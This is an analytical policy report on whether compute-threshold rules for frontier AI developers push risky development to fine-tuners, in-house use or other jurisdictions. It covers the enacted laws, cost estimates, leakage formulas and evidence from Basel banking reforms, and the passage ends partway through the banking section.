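# Do compute-threshold rules on frontier AI labs push risky development elsewhere?

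## What do compute-threshold rules require, and whom do they leave out?

A compute-threshold rule is a law that places duties on anyone who trains an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union has such a rule, and California, New York and Illinois have enacted similar ones. These laws target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, and the few companies that can afford to train them. Smaller developers are mostly unaffected.

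Legislators left smaller developers out on purpose. If the duties fall only on the largest training runs, some dangerous work may continue outside the rules, for example at a company that modifies someone else's model or in a country with no such law. It is therefore unclear whether these rules make dangerous development rarer or mostly change who does it and where. Answering that question starts with the legal texts, because the limits of each law determine where a developer could go to escape it.

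### Why legislators count operations

Training a model means repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. This is all arithmetic, and one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second.

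Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with the A100, an Nvidia chip rated at 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer would need roughly 53,000 of them running for a week to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The American threshold of 10^26 would take ten times as many, or about 44,000 chips running for twelve weeks. Real training runs need more chips or more time, since chips rarely reach their rated speed.

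Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out the fullest early case for using training compute in law. A regulator wants to identify the models that deserve a closer look before they cause harm. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to risk, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins and calculate it cheaply before release. The cloud companies that supply the chips can check the figure without learning trade secrets. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold spares small firms almost automatically.

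Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is connected with danger. The argument for that connection rests on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm, either because someone misuses it or because more people rely on it.

Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to dodge, because a developer who trains with less compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. If that were always true, displacement would hardly be a problem, since escaping the rule would mean giving up most of what made the work risky. But their claim assumes a given model architecture and training algorithm, and their paper describes two ways the link between compute and capability weakens. Better algorithms gradually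 reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Improvements made after the main training run can also raise capability by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) usually uses about 1 percent of the original compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14 percent, leaving aside one small robotics model. Those figures date from 2024, before developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning after the main run, so they probably understate current shares. Even so, a model trained well under the threshold can end up performing like one trained above it.

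For this reason, Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter. Under their proposal, a developer that crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would then determine which precautions it must take. They also accept that any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Training compute for leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds amounts to about 20 months of growth.

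### The laws already enacted

The American figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government when they trained or planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal compute threshold has replaced it.

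The states kept the same compute threshold. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, counts three enacted state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) shows that they are very similar. All three distinguish "frontier developers", who have trained a model above the compute threshold, from "large frontier developers", who also have high revenue. The EU AI Act has a single tier and no revenue test.

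| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Only for the heavier duties: above $500 million a year | Only for the heavier duties | Only for the heavier duties |
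| Main duties | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Large developers publish a safety framework; all frontier developers publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Framework and model reports much as in California; incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file ownership details with the state | As in New York, plus independent audits of large developers |
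| Internal use | Duties attach to models placed on the EU market; no separate report on internal use | The framework must cover decisions about internal use | The framework must cover decisions about internal use | The framework must cover decisions about internal use |
| Who falls outside | Providers of models below the line, unless the Commission designates the model; developers who never offer a model in the EU | Everyone at or below the line; frontier developers with lower revenue escape the framework | As in California | As in California; lower-revenue developers also escape the audit |

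The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if it judges the capabilities equivalent. A European developer that trains at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the rules may therefore still be covered. In the three American states the threshold is strict, so a model just below it falls outside the law however capable it is.

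Internal use means that a developer runs its own model in-house, to write code or do research, without offering it to anyone else. A law that covers only released products does not apply to internal use. The state laws regulate it lightly. They require a large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, but they leave the decision to the company.

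The state laws leave nearly every decision to the company. A developer must publish a safety framework and review it every year. In the framework, it sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, describes its own precautions, and explains how it keeps the model's parameters secure. AEI defends this design, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The penalties are also modest. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in its upper tier, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. The European Act is stricter because a provider must reduce the risks it finds, and the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

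### What Congress is considering

Washington's position has shifted repeatedly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, and that the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate them. By December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, at least one of which relies on a compute threshold.

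That one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft in June, and Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23 as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its definitions show how many separate limits one law can place on whom it covers.

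The July text defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This wording has large consequences for companies that modify other people's models. To qualify as a foundation model, a model must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A biology model trained only on DNA would presumably fail that test however much compute it used, and the bill has no equivalent of the revoked executive order's lower threshold for biological models.

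A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Two higher tiers are based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Duties increase with size, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Large ones must also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. They must write and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual outside audit of whether they followed it. Very large ones must also have a federally licensed verification organisation judge whether their precautions are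 good enough. Civil penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day.

The sponsors say the tiers are meant to spare small firms. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte praised the bill for tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" so that smaller companies could keep building. But a company counts as large only if it passes both tests. An independent laboratory that had spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would fail the revenue test, so it would need no framework and no audit. The transparency report is due only at release, so until then the laboratory would have little to file apart from reports of safety incidents. A company can do a great deal of dangerous work before its sales reach $50 million. As the Future of Privacy Forum noted, the June draft applied the $50 million test to every frontier developer, so under that draft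 the same laboratory would not have counted as a frontier developer at all.

The July text also requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, and allows the Under Secretary to raise them but not lower them. An Under Secretary who found that dangerous models had begun to appear at 5 × 10^25 would have to go back to Congress. This restriction is strange because greater efficiency lets developers reach a given capability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler list as a reason to lower a threshold. They also give reasons to raise one, such as evidence that models just above it are harmless, or a growing number of small firms crossing it as computing gets cheaper.

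Trahan issued a revised FRONTIER Act in November, without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with its two new rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Under all three bills, a new regulator inside the Commerce Department would set up a programme of model evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

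The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use, so that a developer could not avoid the test by keeping a model to itself. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, limit the inputs to development, and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three. They say its biggest problem is time, because most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once.

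Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would create a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models.

Neither of these two newer bills has a publicly reported compute figure. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, refers to "frontier models" and "frontier labs" without a number, and Hashim and colleagues' comparison has none for either bill. Both may use 10^26, as nearly every American text so far has done, but a regulator with its own evaluators could instead define its targets by what models can do.

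### What the administration already does

While Congress drafts legislation, the White House has been holding back model releases without a statute directing it to. An executive order of June 2026 set up a review of up to 30 days in which developers could give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stressed that the scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Within weeks, however, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model and approved access customer by customer, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump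 administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same report, a White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

The criteria are hard to establish. Officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Two months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's nominally independent AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration does now. That seems a fair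 reading of the administration's conduct, despite the official denial. The little public information about the arrangement suggests that cyber capability, rather than a compute threshold, determines which models are covered, so a developer could not count on avoiding it by training a smaller model.

### Displacement, diffusion and the perimeter

A rule's regulatory perimeter is the line between those it covers and those it does not. Under the state laws, coverage depends first on a threshold of 10^26 operations and then on a revenue figure. Under the European Act, it depends on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission has some room to change, and on whether the model is on the EU market.

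Dangerous work can occur outside a rule's reach through displacement or diffusion. Displacement is dangerous work done outside the rule's reach because the rule exists. Diffusion is the spread of capability to more actors that would happen even without the rule. Suppose one company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations but cuts it to 9 × 10^25 to stay under the California statute's threshold. Another trains at 9 × 10^25 because better algorithms have made that enough for its purposes. The two models would look similar to an outsider, but repealing the law would change only the first company's behaviour. Claims that rules "push" AI development elsewhere often confuse displacement with diffusion.

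Displaced work has four plausible destinations:

- Fine-tuners could take a model that already exists and add dangerous abilities to it with far less compute than the original run needed.
- Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, and of smaller models could supply risky capabilities from below the threshold.
- A developer could spread one large training run over many small sites, so that no single site looks large enough to attract attention.
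- Developers could move their training runs, or their whole companies, to countries without such rules.

How strongly a rule pushes anyone towards these exits should depend on what it requires, and frontier AI regulation now includes two very different burdens, disclosure and release approval. A disclosure law like California's requires a company to write and publish documents and report accidents. For a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, that is a small expense, surely smaller than the cost of deliberately training a weaker model to avoid the law. Under release approval, a regulator can block a release or approve it one customer at a time, which can cost a developer months of sales on a product that it spent billions to build.

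The two burdens may also push developers in different directions. A disclosure duty that begins at 10^26 operations gives a developer a weak reason to train just below that figure. An approval requirement that applies at release gives it a reason to keep the model for its own use or launch in another country first, largely regardless of the size of the training run. So if few companies try to avoid California's disclosure law, that would be poor evidence of how they would respond to a licensing requirement.

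## When would a developer avoid such a rule, and how could displacement be measured?

A developer planning a training run large enough to be covered by a compute-threshold rule can comply, use less compute to stay below the threshold, or move the run to another country, which has its own costs. Where the duties begin only at release, it can also build the model and keep it for its own staff. A company that cared only about profit would choose the cheapest option, so the expected displacement depends mostly on a few costs. Publicly available figures give a rough idea of several of them.

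### What a run costs and what compliance costs

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the developer pays roughly $140 million. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million.

Published estimates differ widely from this figure, mainly because they count different things. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the California bill, reports expert estimates in the "high tens of millions of dollars" for a training run at the threshold. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates almost €2 billion for a 10^26 model because it includes the full purchase price of the hardware and a year of salaries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost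 of whole training programmes for the 2026 generation of frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, produced the most useful estimate of compliance costs, although it covers the European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the AI Act, not the version that passed. The Future Society assumed that testing a 10^24 FLOP model would take five extra people three months, at San Francisco salaries, and that each tenfold increase in compute would add a third to the time. With outside evaluation and documentation included, the total was about €1 million for a 10^25 FLOP model, or 0.42 percent of the investment, and about €1.4 million for a 10^26 FLOP model, or 0.07 percent.

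Those percentages are tiny partly because the investment figure includes so much hardware. If one euro is treated as one dollar, the same sums are 1 percent of the $140 million rental bill for the larger run and 7 percent of the $14 million bill for the smaller one. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and its total excludes the cost of fixing problems found in testing. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for the rules now in force.

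A rule that only requires reporting costs less. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. Its Federal Register notice (2024) estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated that this would be 333 hours each for 15 companies. Rinehart also reports that three trade associations called the official figure far too low, and that the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments firm suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Three chatbots that Rinehart asked to answer as compliance officers gave estimates from 280 to 1,140 hours, which are a rough check at best. Even the highest dollar figure is about 0.6 percent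 of the compute bill for one 10^26 run.

A developer could also break the law. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum fine for one violation would then be about as much as The Future Society's estimate of the cost of compliance. A cynical company might find it simpler to ignore the law than to redesign a training run to avoid it, though bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine.

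### What delay costs

Approval requirements could cost a developer much more than paperwork because they can delay a release. There seems to be no published estimate of what a delay costs, but a rough calculation gives the scale. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that California counts as a large frontier developer, takes in about $41 million in 30 days, the maximum length of the federal government's voluntary review. If all that revenue depended on the new model, and customers never made up the missed purchases, a 30-day delay would cost nearly 30 times as much as the paperwork.

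Both assumptions exaggerate the loss, since older models keep selling and many customers will wait. But the largest developers earn many times $500 million, and a competitor may release a better model during the month. If the regulator refuses release, the developer loses most of what it spent on the model, except for any value it can get by using the model itself.

### Who would cut a run short

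A developer that stays below the threshold gives up some capability, and how much depends on the size of the run it had planned. Assume that each doubling of training compute adds the same amount of value. Assume also that a developer free of any rule buys compute until the last dollar spent brings in just one dollar. The last slice of compute is then barely worth its price, so giving it up costs very little. Under these assumptions, a developer that wanted n × 10^26 FLOP and stops at 10^26 loses

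$140 million × (n ln n − n + 1),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26, the loss is about $2.6 million. For a planned run of 10^27, it is about $2 billion.

A $1.4 million compliance cost would therefore tempt only developers planning runs between 10^26 and about 1.15 × 10^26. If crossing the threshold also caused a delay costing $41 million, developers planning runs of up to about 1.9 × 10^26 would be tempted. Compute plays a smaller role at the European threshold, where a €1 million compliance cost would tempt developers planning runs of up to about 1.4 × 10^25, unless they expected the Commission to designate their models anyway.

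The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern should hold more generally. Small burdens can lead developers already near the threshold to shrink their training runs, but only slightly. A frontier company planning a run several times the threshold would have no good reason to shrink it to avoid some paperwork.

This calculation assumes that less compute means a weaker model, but developers have ways around that. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using extra compute when the model answers questions (inference). None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* reviews attaches any duty to inference compute. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs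 of a large one. The better these methods work, the less a developer gives up by staying below the threshold, and the larger a planned run can be before the developer would rather comply than shrink it.

### Keeping the model in-house

Internal use requires no cut in compute. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes why companies want to use models internally regardless of such rules. Internal versions often have fewer restrictions, and some are "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Staff can give them access to private code and let them launch training runs. Regulators can also learn about a released model from user reports, outside research and press coverage, but for an internal one they depend on what the company tells them.

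Laws differ in how far they cover such models. Kwon and Casper found the widest gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, whose enforcement provisions applied only when a developer released a system externally. They read the EU AI Act as probably covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for scientific research. Pistillo (2025) examined the relevant articles in more detail in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and still called their application to internal deployment "an open question". That uncertainty could encourage a developer to hold a model back from release, since the developer can argue that its duties have not yet begun.

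California and New York explicitly mention internal use and require regular summaries of its risks. But Kwon and Casper point out that the statutes leave trigger terms such as "extensively" undefined, and that neither state can independently verify what it receives. According to the California Assembly analysis, California legislators removed risk assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements, so the state receives only confidential summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of internally deployed models.

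While a regulator decides whether to approve a release, the developer gives up sales but still benefits from using the model internally. That benefit grows the more the model speeds up AI research, so avoiding a rule by not releasing a model becomes more attractive as models improve.

Still, developers were using unreleased models internally long before compute-threshold rules existed. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in March 2023, when no such rule applied to it. An unreleased model is therefore weak evidence of displacement. Better evidence would be a gap between first internal use and release that grows after an approval requirement takes effect, by more than the time needed for testing.

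### The leakage arithmetic

Suppose a rule removes 100 units of dangerous work from covered developers, and 30 units reappear outside its reach because of the rule. The leakage rate is 0.3. If each displaced unit is twice as risky as before, perhaps because the new developer tests less or secures its models badly, those 30 units carry as much risk as 60 of the original ones. The net reduction is 40. In general,

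net reduction = R × (1 − L × k),

where R is the amount of work removed, L is the leakage rate, and k is the risk of a displaced unit relative to a removed one. The rule backfires when L × k exceeds one. With a leakage rate of 0.3, displaced work would have to be more than 3.3 times as risky as the work it replaced. If displaced work is twice as risky, more than half of it would have to reappear.

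The value of k depends heavily on where the work goes. A company that trims its run to 10^26 FLOP produces a slightly weaker model, so k may be a little below one. If the work moves to a less careful developer building on someone else's model, k could be well above one. Economists have estimated leakage in bank lending, but nobody has measured L or k for AI.

If diffusion would have produced 20 of the 30 outside units without the rule, only ten are displaced, the leakage rate is 0.1, and the net reduction is 80. An observer who attributed all 30 to the rule would underestimate its benefit by half.

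A weak rule can backfire even if it displaces little development. A disclosure law, for example, does not directly remove any dangerous work, though it may make covered developers somewhat more careful. If that care reduces risk by only two units, displacement that adds three units elsewhere is enough for the law to backfire. Displacement is unlikely, however, because the law places only a small burden on developers.

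### How a weak safety standard can backfire

A rule can also backfire when no developer avoids it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen in a game between a "generalist", who builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", who adapts it for a particular use. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum safety level for one or both of them. The two companies then bargain over how to split the revenue, and both get nothing if either walks away. Next, the generalist chooses how much to invest in the model, and the specialist decides how much to add.

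In the simplest version, the only thing they invest in is safety. Let b0 be the safety level when the generalist finishes and b1 the final level. Revenue is r × b1, and the generalist receives a share d of it. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

- Generalist's profit: d × r × b1 − c0 × b0²
- Specialist's profit: (1 − d) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

Suppose r, c0 and c1 all equal one and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, for a final level of 0.5, and makes a profit of about 0.19.

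If a rule requires only the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49, the generalist invests nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless. The specialist makes the whole investment and earns a profit of only about 0.005, while the generalist's profit rises to 0.245. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to exactly that minimum, a loss of up to a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the generalist earns more by investing as before.

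Laufer and colleagues proved that such a minimum exists in every game of this simple kind with quadratic costs, provided that both companies receive part of the revenue. The minimum has to bind only the specialist and be below the safety level that the two companies would have reached without regulation. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the generalist takes a larger share of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found that standards could backfire there too, again when they were weak and fell mainly on the specialist.

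Standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company wanted the other to invest more, but without the rule neither could rely on the other to do so.

The paper's result is a warning about laws that regulate only applications of AI and leave the underlying models alone. It is not an argument against modest AI regulation in general, though the title suggests one. Compute thresholds mostly bind the company that trains the original model, which is the generalist in the paper's game. In the simple version of the game, a minimum that makes the generalist add 0.35 instead of 0.25 raises final safety by the full 0.1, because the specialist still adds 0.25. In the paper's main illustration, with one generalist and three specialists, regulating the generalist alone raised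 safety slightly in all three markets. The basic game has no unregulated generalist to whom a specialist could switch, so it cannot show whether a threshold would drive business to one.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are much less concerned about light rules. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A requirement to register models above a compute threshold is process regulation. They think the worst outcome would be some companies doing more paperwork than regulators intended, a risk they call "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. They accept that risk assessments cost more than registration, but note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to doing them.

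The cost figures support them on registration. A few hundred hours of work, or even a few thousand, will not make a developer relocate a $140 million training run. However, they do not discuss displacement, and another part of their argument suggests that the burdens may not be negligible. They want developers to document risks partly because courts and the public could then use the documents against careless companies. As they note, lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing for this reason. If the threat of lawsuits is strong enough to change how a developer manages risk, the developer will count it as a cost of compliance. The Future Society and the Commerce Department left that cost out, so disclosure may be more expensive than their figures suggest, especially for a company with risks it wants to hide.

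### How to detect displacement

The most direct test is to check for bunching just below the threshold. Researchers plot the number of models by training compute and fit a smooth curve to the data well away from the threshold to estimate how many models would normally fall into each range. If developers are avoiding the rule, there will be more models than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. The size of the excess gives an estimate of how many developers changed their plans. A cluster that predates the law would need another explanation.

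Researchers can compare affected and unaffected developers before and after a rule to estimate whether it delays releases or keeps models in-house, which bunching cannot show. Suppose covered developers used to take four months to release a finished model and now take seven, while other developers went from four to five. The wait grew by three months for covered developers and one month for the others, so the estimated effect of the rule is two months. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, a strong assumption when the covered group contains the largest companies in the industry. Frontier developers just above and just below California's revenue threshold would make a fairer comparison, if there were enough of them.

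Timing provides a further check, because avoidance should begin around the date when a rule is announced or takes effect and fade after repeal. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29. The revoked executive order, whose 10^26 threshold appeared in October 2023 and disappeared in January 2025, is a weak test because almost no developers had models near the threshold and so had a reason to respond. The Commerce Department observed in 2024 that it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

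No one seems to have published any of these tests using data on AI models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), one of the few studies of developers' public response to the European Act, found 1,394 pages that mentioned the Act on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Of these, 1,128 contained short statements about compliance or responsibility. The data are a single snapshot from September 2026, so they cannot show whether anyone changed or withheld a model because of the law.

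Part of the difficulty is that there are few large models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that 40 percent of it would go to training released models at first, falling to 30 percent from 2027. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts of the running total, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

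| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the true counts all fell within its intervals. They also forecast that a moving threshold, set to include models within a factor of ten of the largest, would cover 14 to 16 new models each year.

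The intervals on these forecasts are too wide for them to serve as a baseline. Kumar and Manning warn that regulation may discourage companies from releasing covered models, in which case the true count would fall below their forecasts. But a rule could eliminate a third of the models expected above 10^26 by the end of 2026, and the total would still be well inside the range.

Bunching would be hard to see as well. The median forecast is about 22 models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about one is close enough to the threshold for a $1.4 million compliance bill to affect it. A delay costing $41 million would affect about six. Outsiders have to estimate the compute behind many of these models, and a 20 percent error could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Models that companies never release may not appear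 in the data, so a count of released models would miss any work the rule had pushed in-house.

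## Where did risk go after the Basel banking reforms?

Economists have measured displacement in banking, where regulators have changed the rules several times and keep records of individual loans. Banking resembles frontier AI in some ways. The largest banks face the strictest rules, and companies can often borrow from lenders the rules don't cover. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators from the main economies agreed on tougher bank rules called Basel III. Banks' share of US corporate lending has since fallen sharply, and critics blame the rules.

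### Why a loan might leave a bank

A bank funds its loans partly with deposits and other borrowing, and partly with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money. When borrowers default, shareholders take the losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. According to *Higher capital requirements and credit supply* (Galardo and Vacca, 2022), Basel III raised the minimum for Tier 1 capital, the kind that absorbs losses best, from 4 to 6 percent and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. It also lets national regulators demand up to 2.5 percent more when credit is growing fast.

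A bank once needed $4 million of Tier 1 capital behind a $100 million corporate loan with a risk weight of 100 percent. It now needs $8.5 million. If shareholders expect a return eight percentage points above what the bank pays depositors, the extra $4.5 million costs $360,000 a year, or 0.36 percent of the loan. The bank can accept a lower profit, charge the borrower more, or sell the loan to a nonbank lender, such as an insurer, a hedge fund or a private credit fund, which does not have to meet the bank's capital ratio. Some economists doubt that capital is this expensive, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return. If they are right, banks have less reason to sell loans.

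The complaint that Basel III pushed risk out of the banks can mean three things. Lending moves when a nonbank makes or buys a loan that a bank would otherwise have held. Risk moves when someone else bears the possible losses, even if the bank keeps the loan. Total risk rises only if the financial system becomes more prone to crises or less able to absorb them. A bank that sells a loan to a pension fund moves both lending and risk, but total risk may well fall, because pensioners cannot demand their money back overnight as depositors can.

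### How much lending moved

The clearest leakage rate comes from Britain, before Basel III. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used data from 1998 to 2007, when the Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, from 8 to 23 percent. The authority based these ratios mainly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting rather than its recent loan losses, so its decisions worked almost like an experiment. British branches of foreign banks were exempt and answered to their home regulators, who typically required 8 percent.

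When the authority raised a bank's minimum by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 points. For every 1 percent that regulated banks cut, foreign branches lending to the same industries expanded by about 3 percent. But the branches were small. The average branch lent £630 million and the average regulated bank £9.5 billion, and there were 173 branches to 104 banks. The leakage rate was therefore about

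3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33.

Roughly a third of the lending that the rule removed came back through the branches. The 3.0 is an average over six versions of the analysis, and using the lowest and highest values gives leakage of 30 to 36 percent, before allowing for statistical error. Aiyar and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because it excludes loans made from abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds. They also note that it could be too high, since a bank may cut lending more when only its own requirement rises than when every competitor's rises too. These displaced loans went to other banks under a different regulator, so they may not have become much riskier.

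In South Korea, leakage appears to have been far larger. In *Capital Regulation and Shadow Finance*, Lee, Lee and Paluszynski (2022) followed the loans of 2,204 listed companies from 2013 to 2019, while the Tier 1 requirement rose from 4 to 8.5 percent. According to an earlier version of the paper (2020), bank credit fell from 160 trillion to 120 trillion won, while nonbank credit rose from just under 120 trillion to a peak of 170 trillion. From 2016, when the new rules began to bind, nonbank credit grew up to ten percentage points faster than bank credit.

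To estimate how much of the growth in nonbank lending the rules caused, Lee and colleagues built a model of the Korean economy and raised the capital requirement in it. Banks in the model lend less, so interest rates on loans rise while rates on deposits fall. Companies with spare cash can then earn more by lending it themselves than by leaving it in a bank. In the model, Basel III accounts for about three quarters of the growth in nonbank lending. This shift doesn't require anyone to evade the rules, because the new lenders are responding to a better price. Displacement in AI could work the same way if a rule raised the price of a capability and so drew in suppliers that the rule didn't cover.

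In the model, bank lending falls by 21 percent in the long run and nonbank lending rises by 25 percent. Based on the starting totals, banks lend about 34 trillion won less and nonbanks lend about 30 trillion won more, a leakage rate of about 0.9. The changes were smaller in the 2020 version, at 14 and 17 percent, but they imply almost the same rate.

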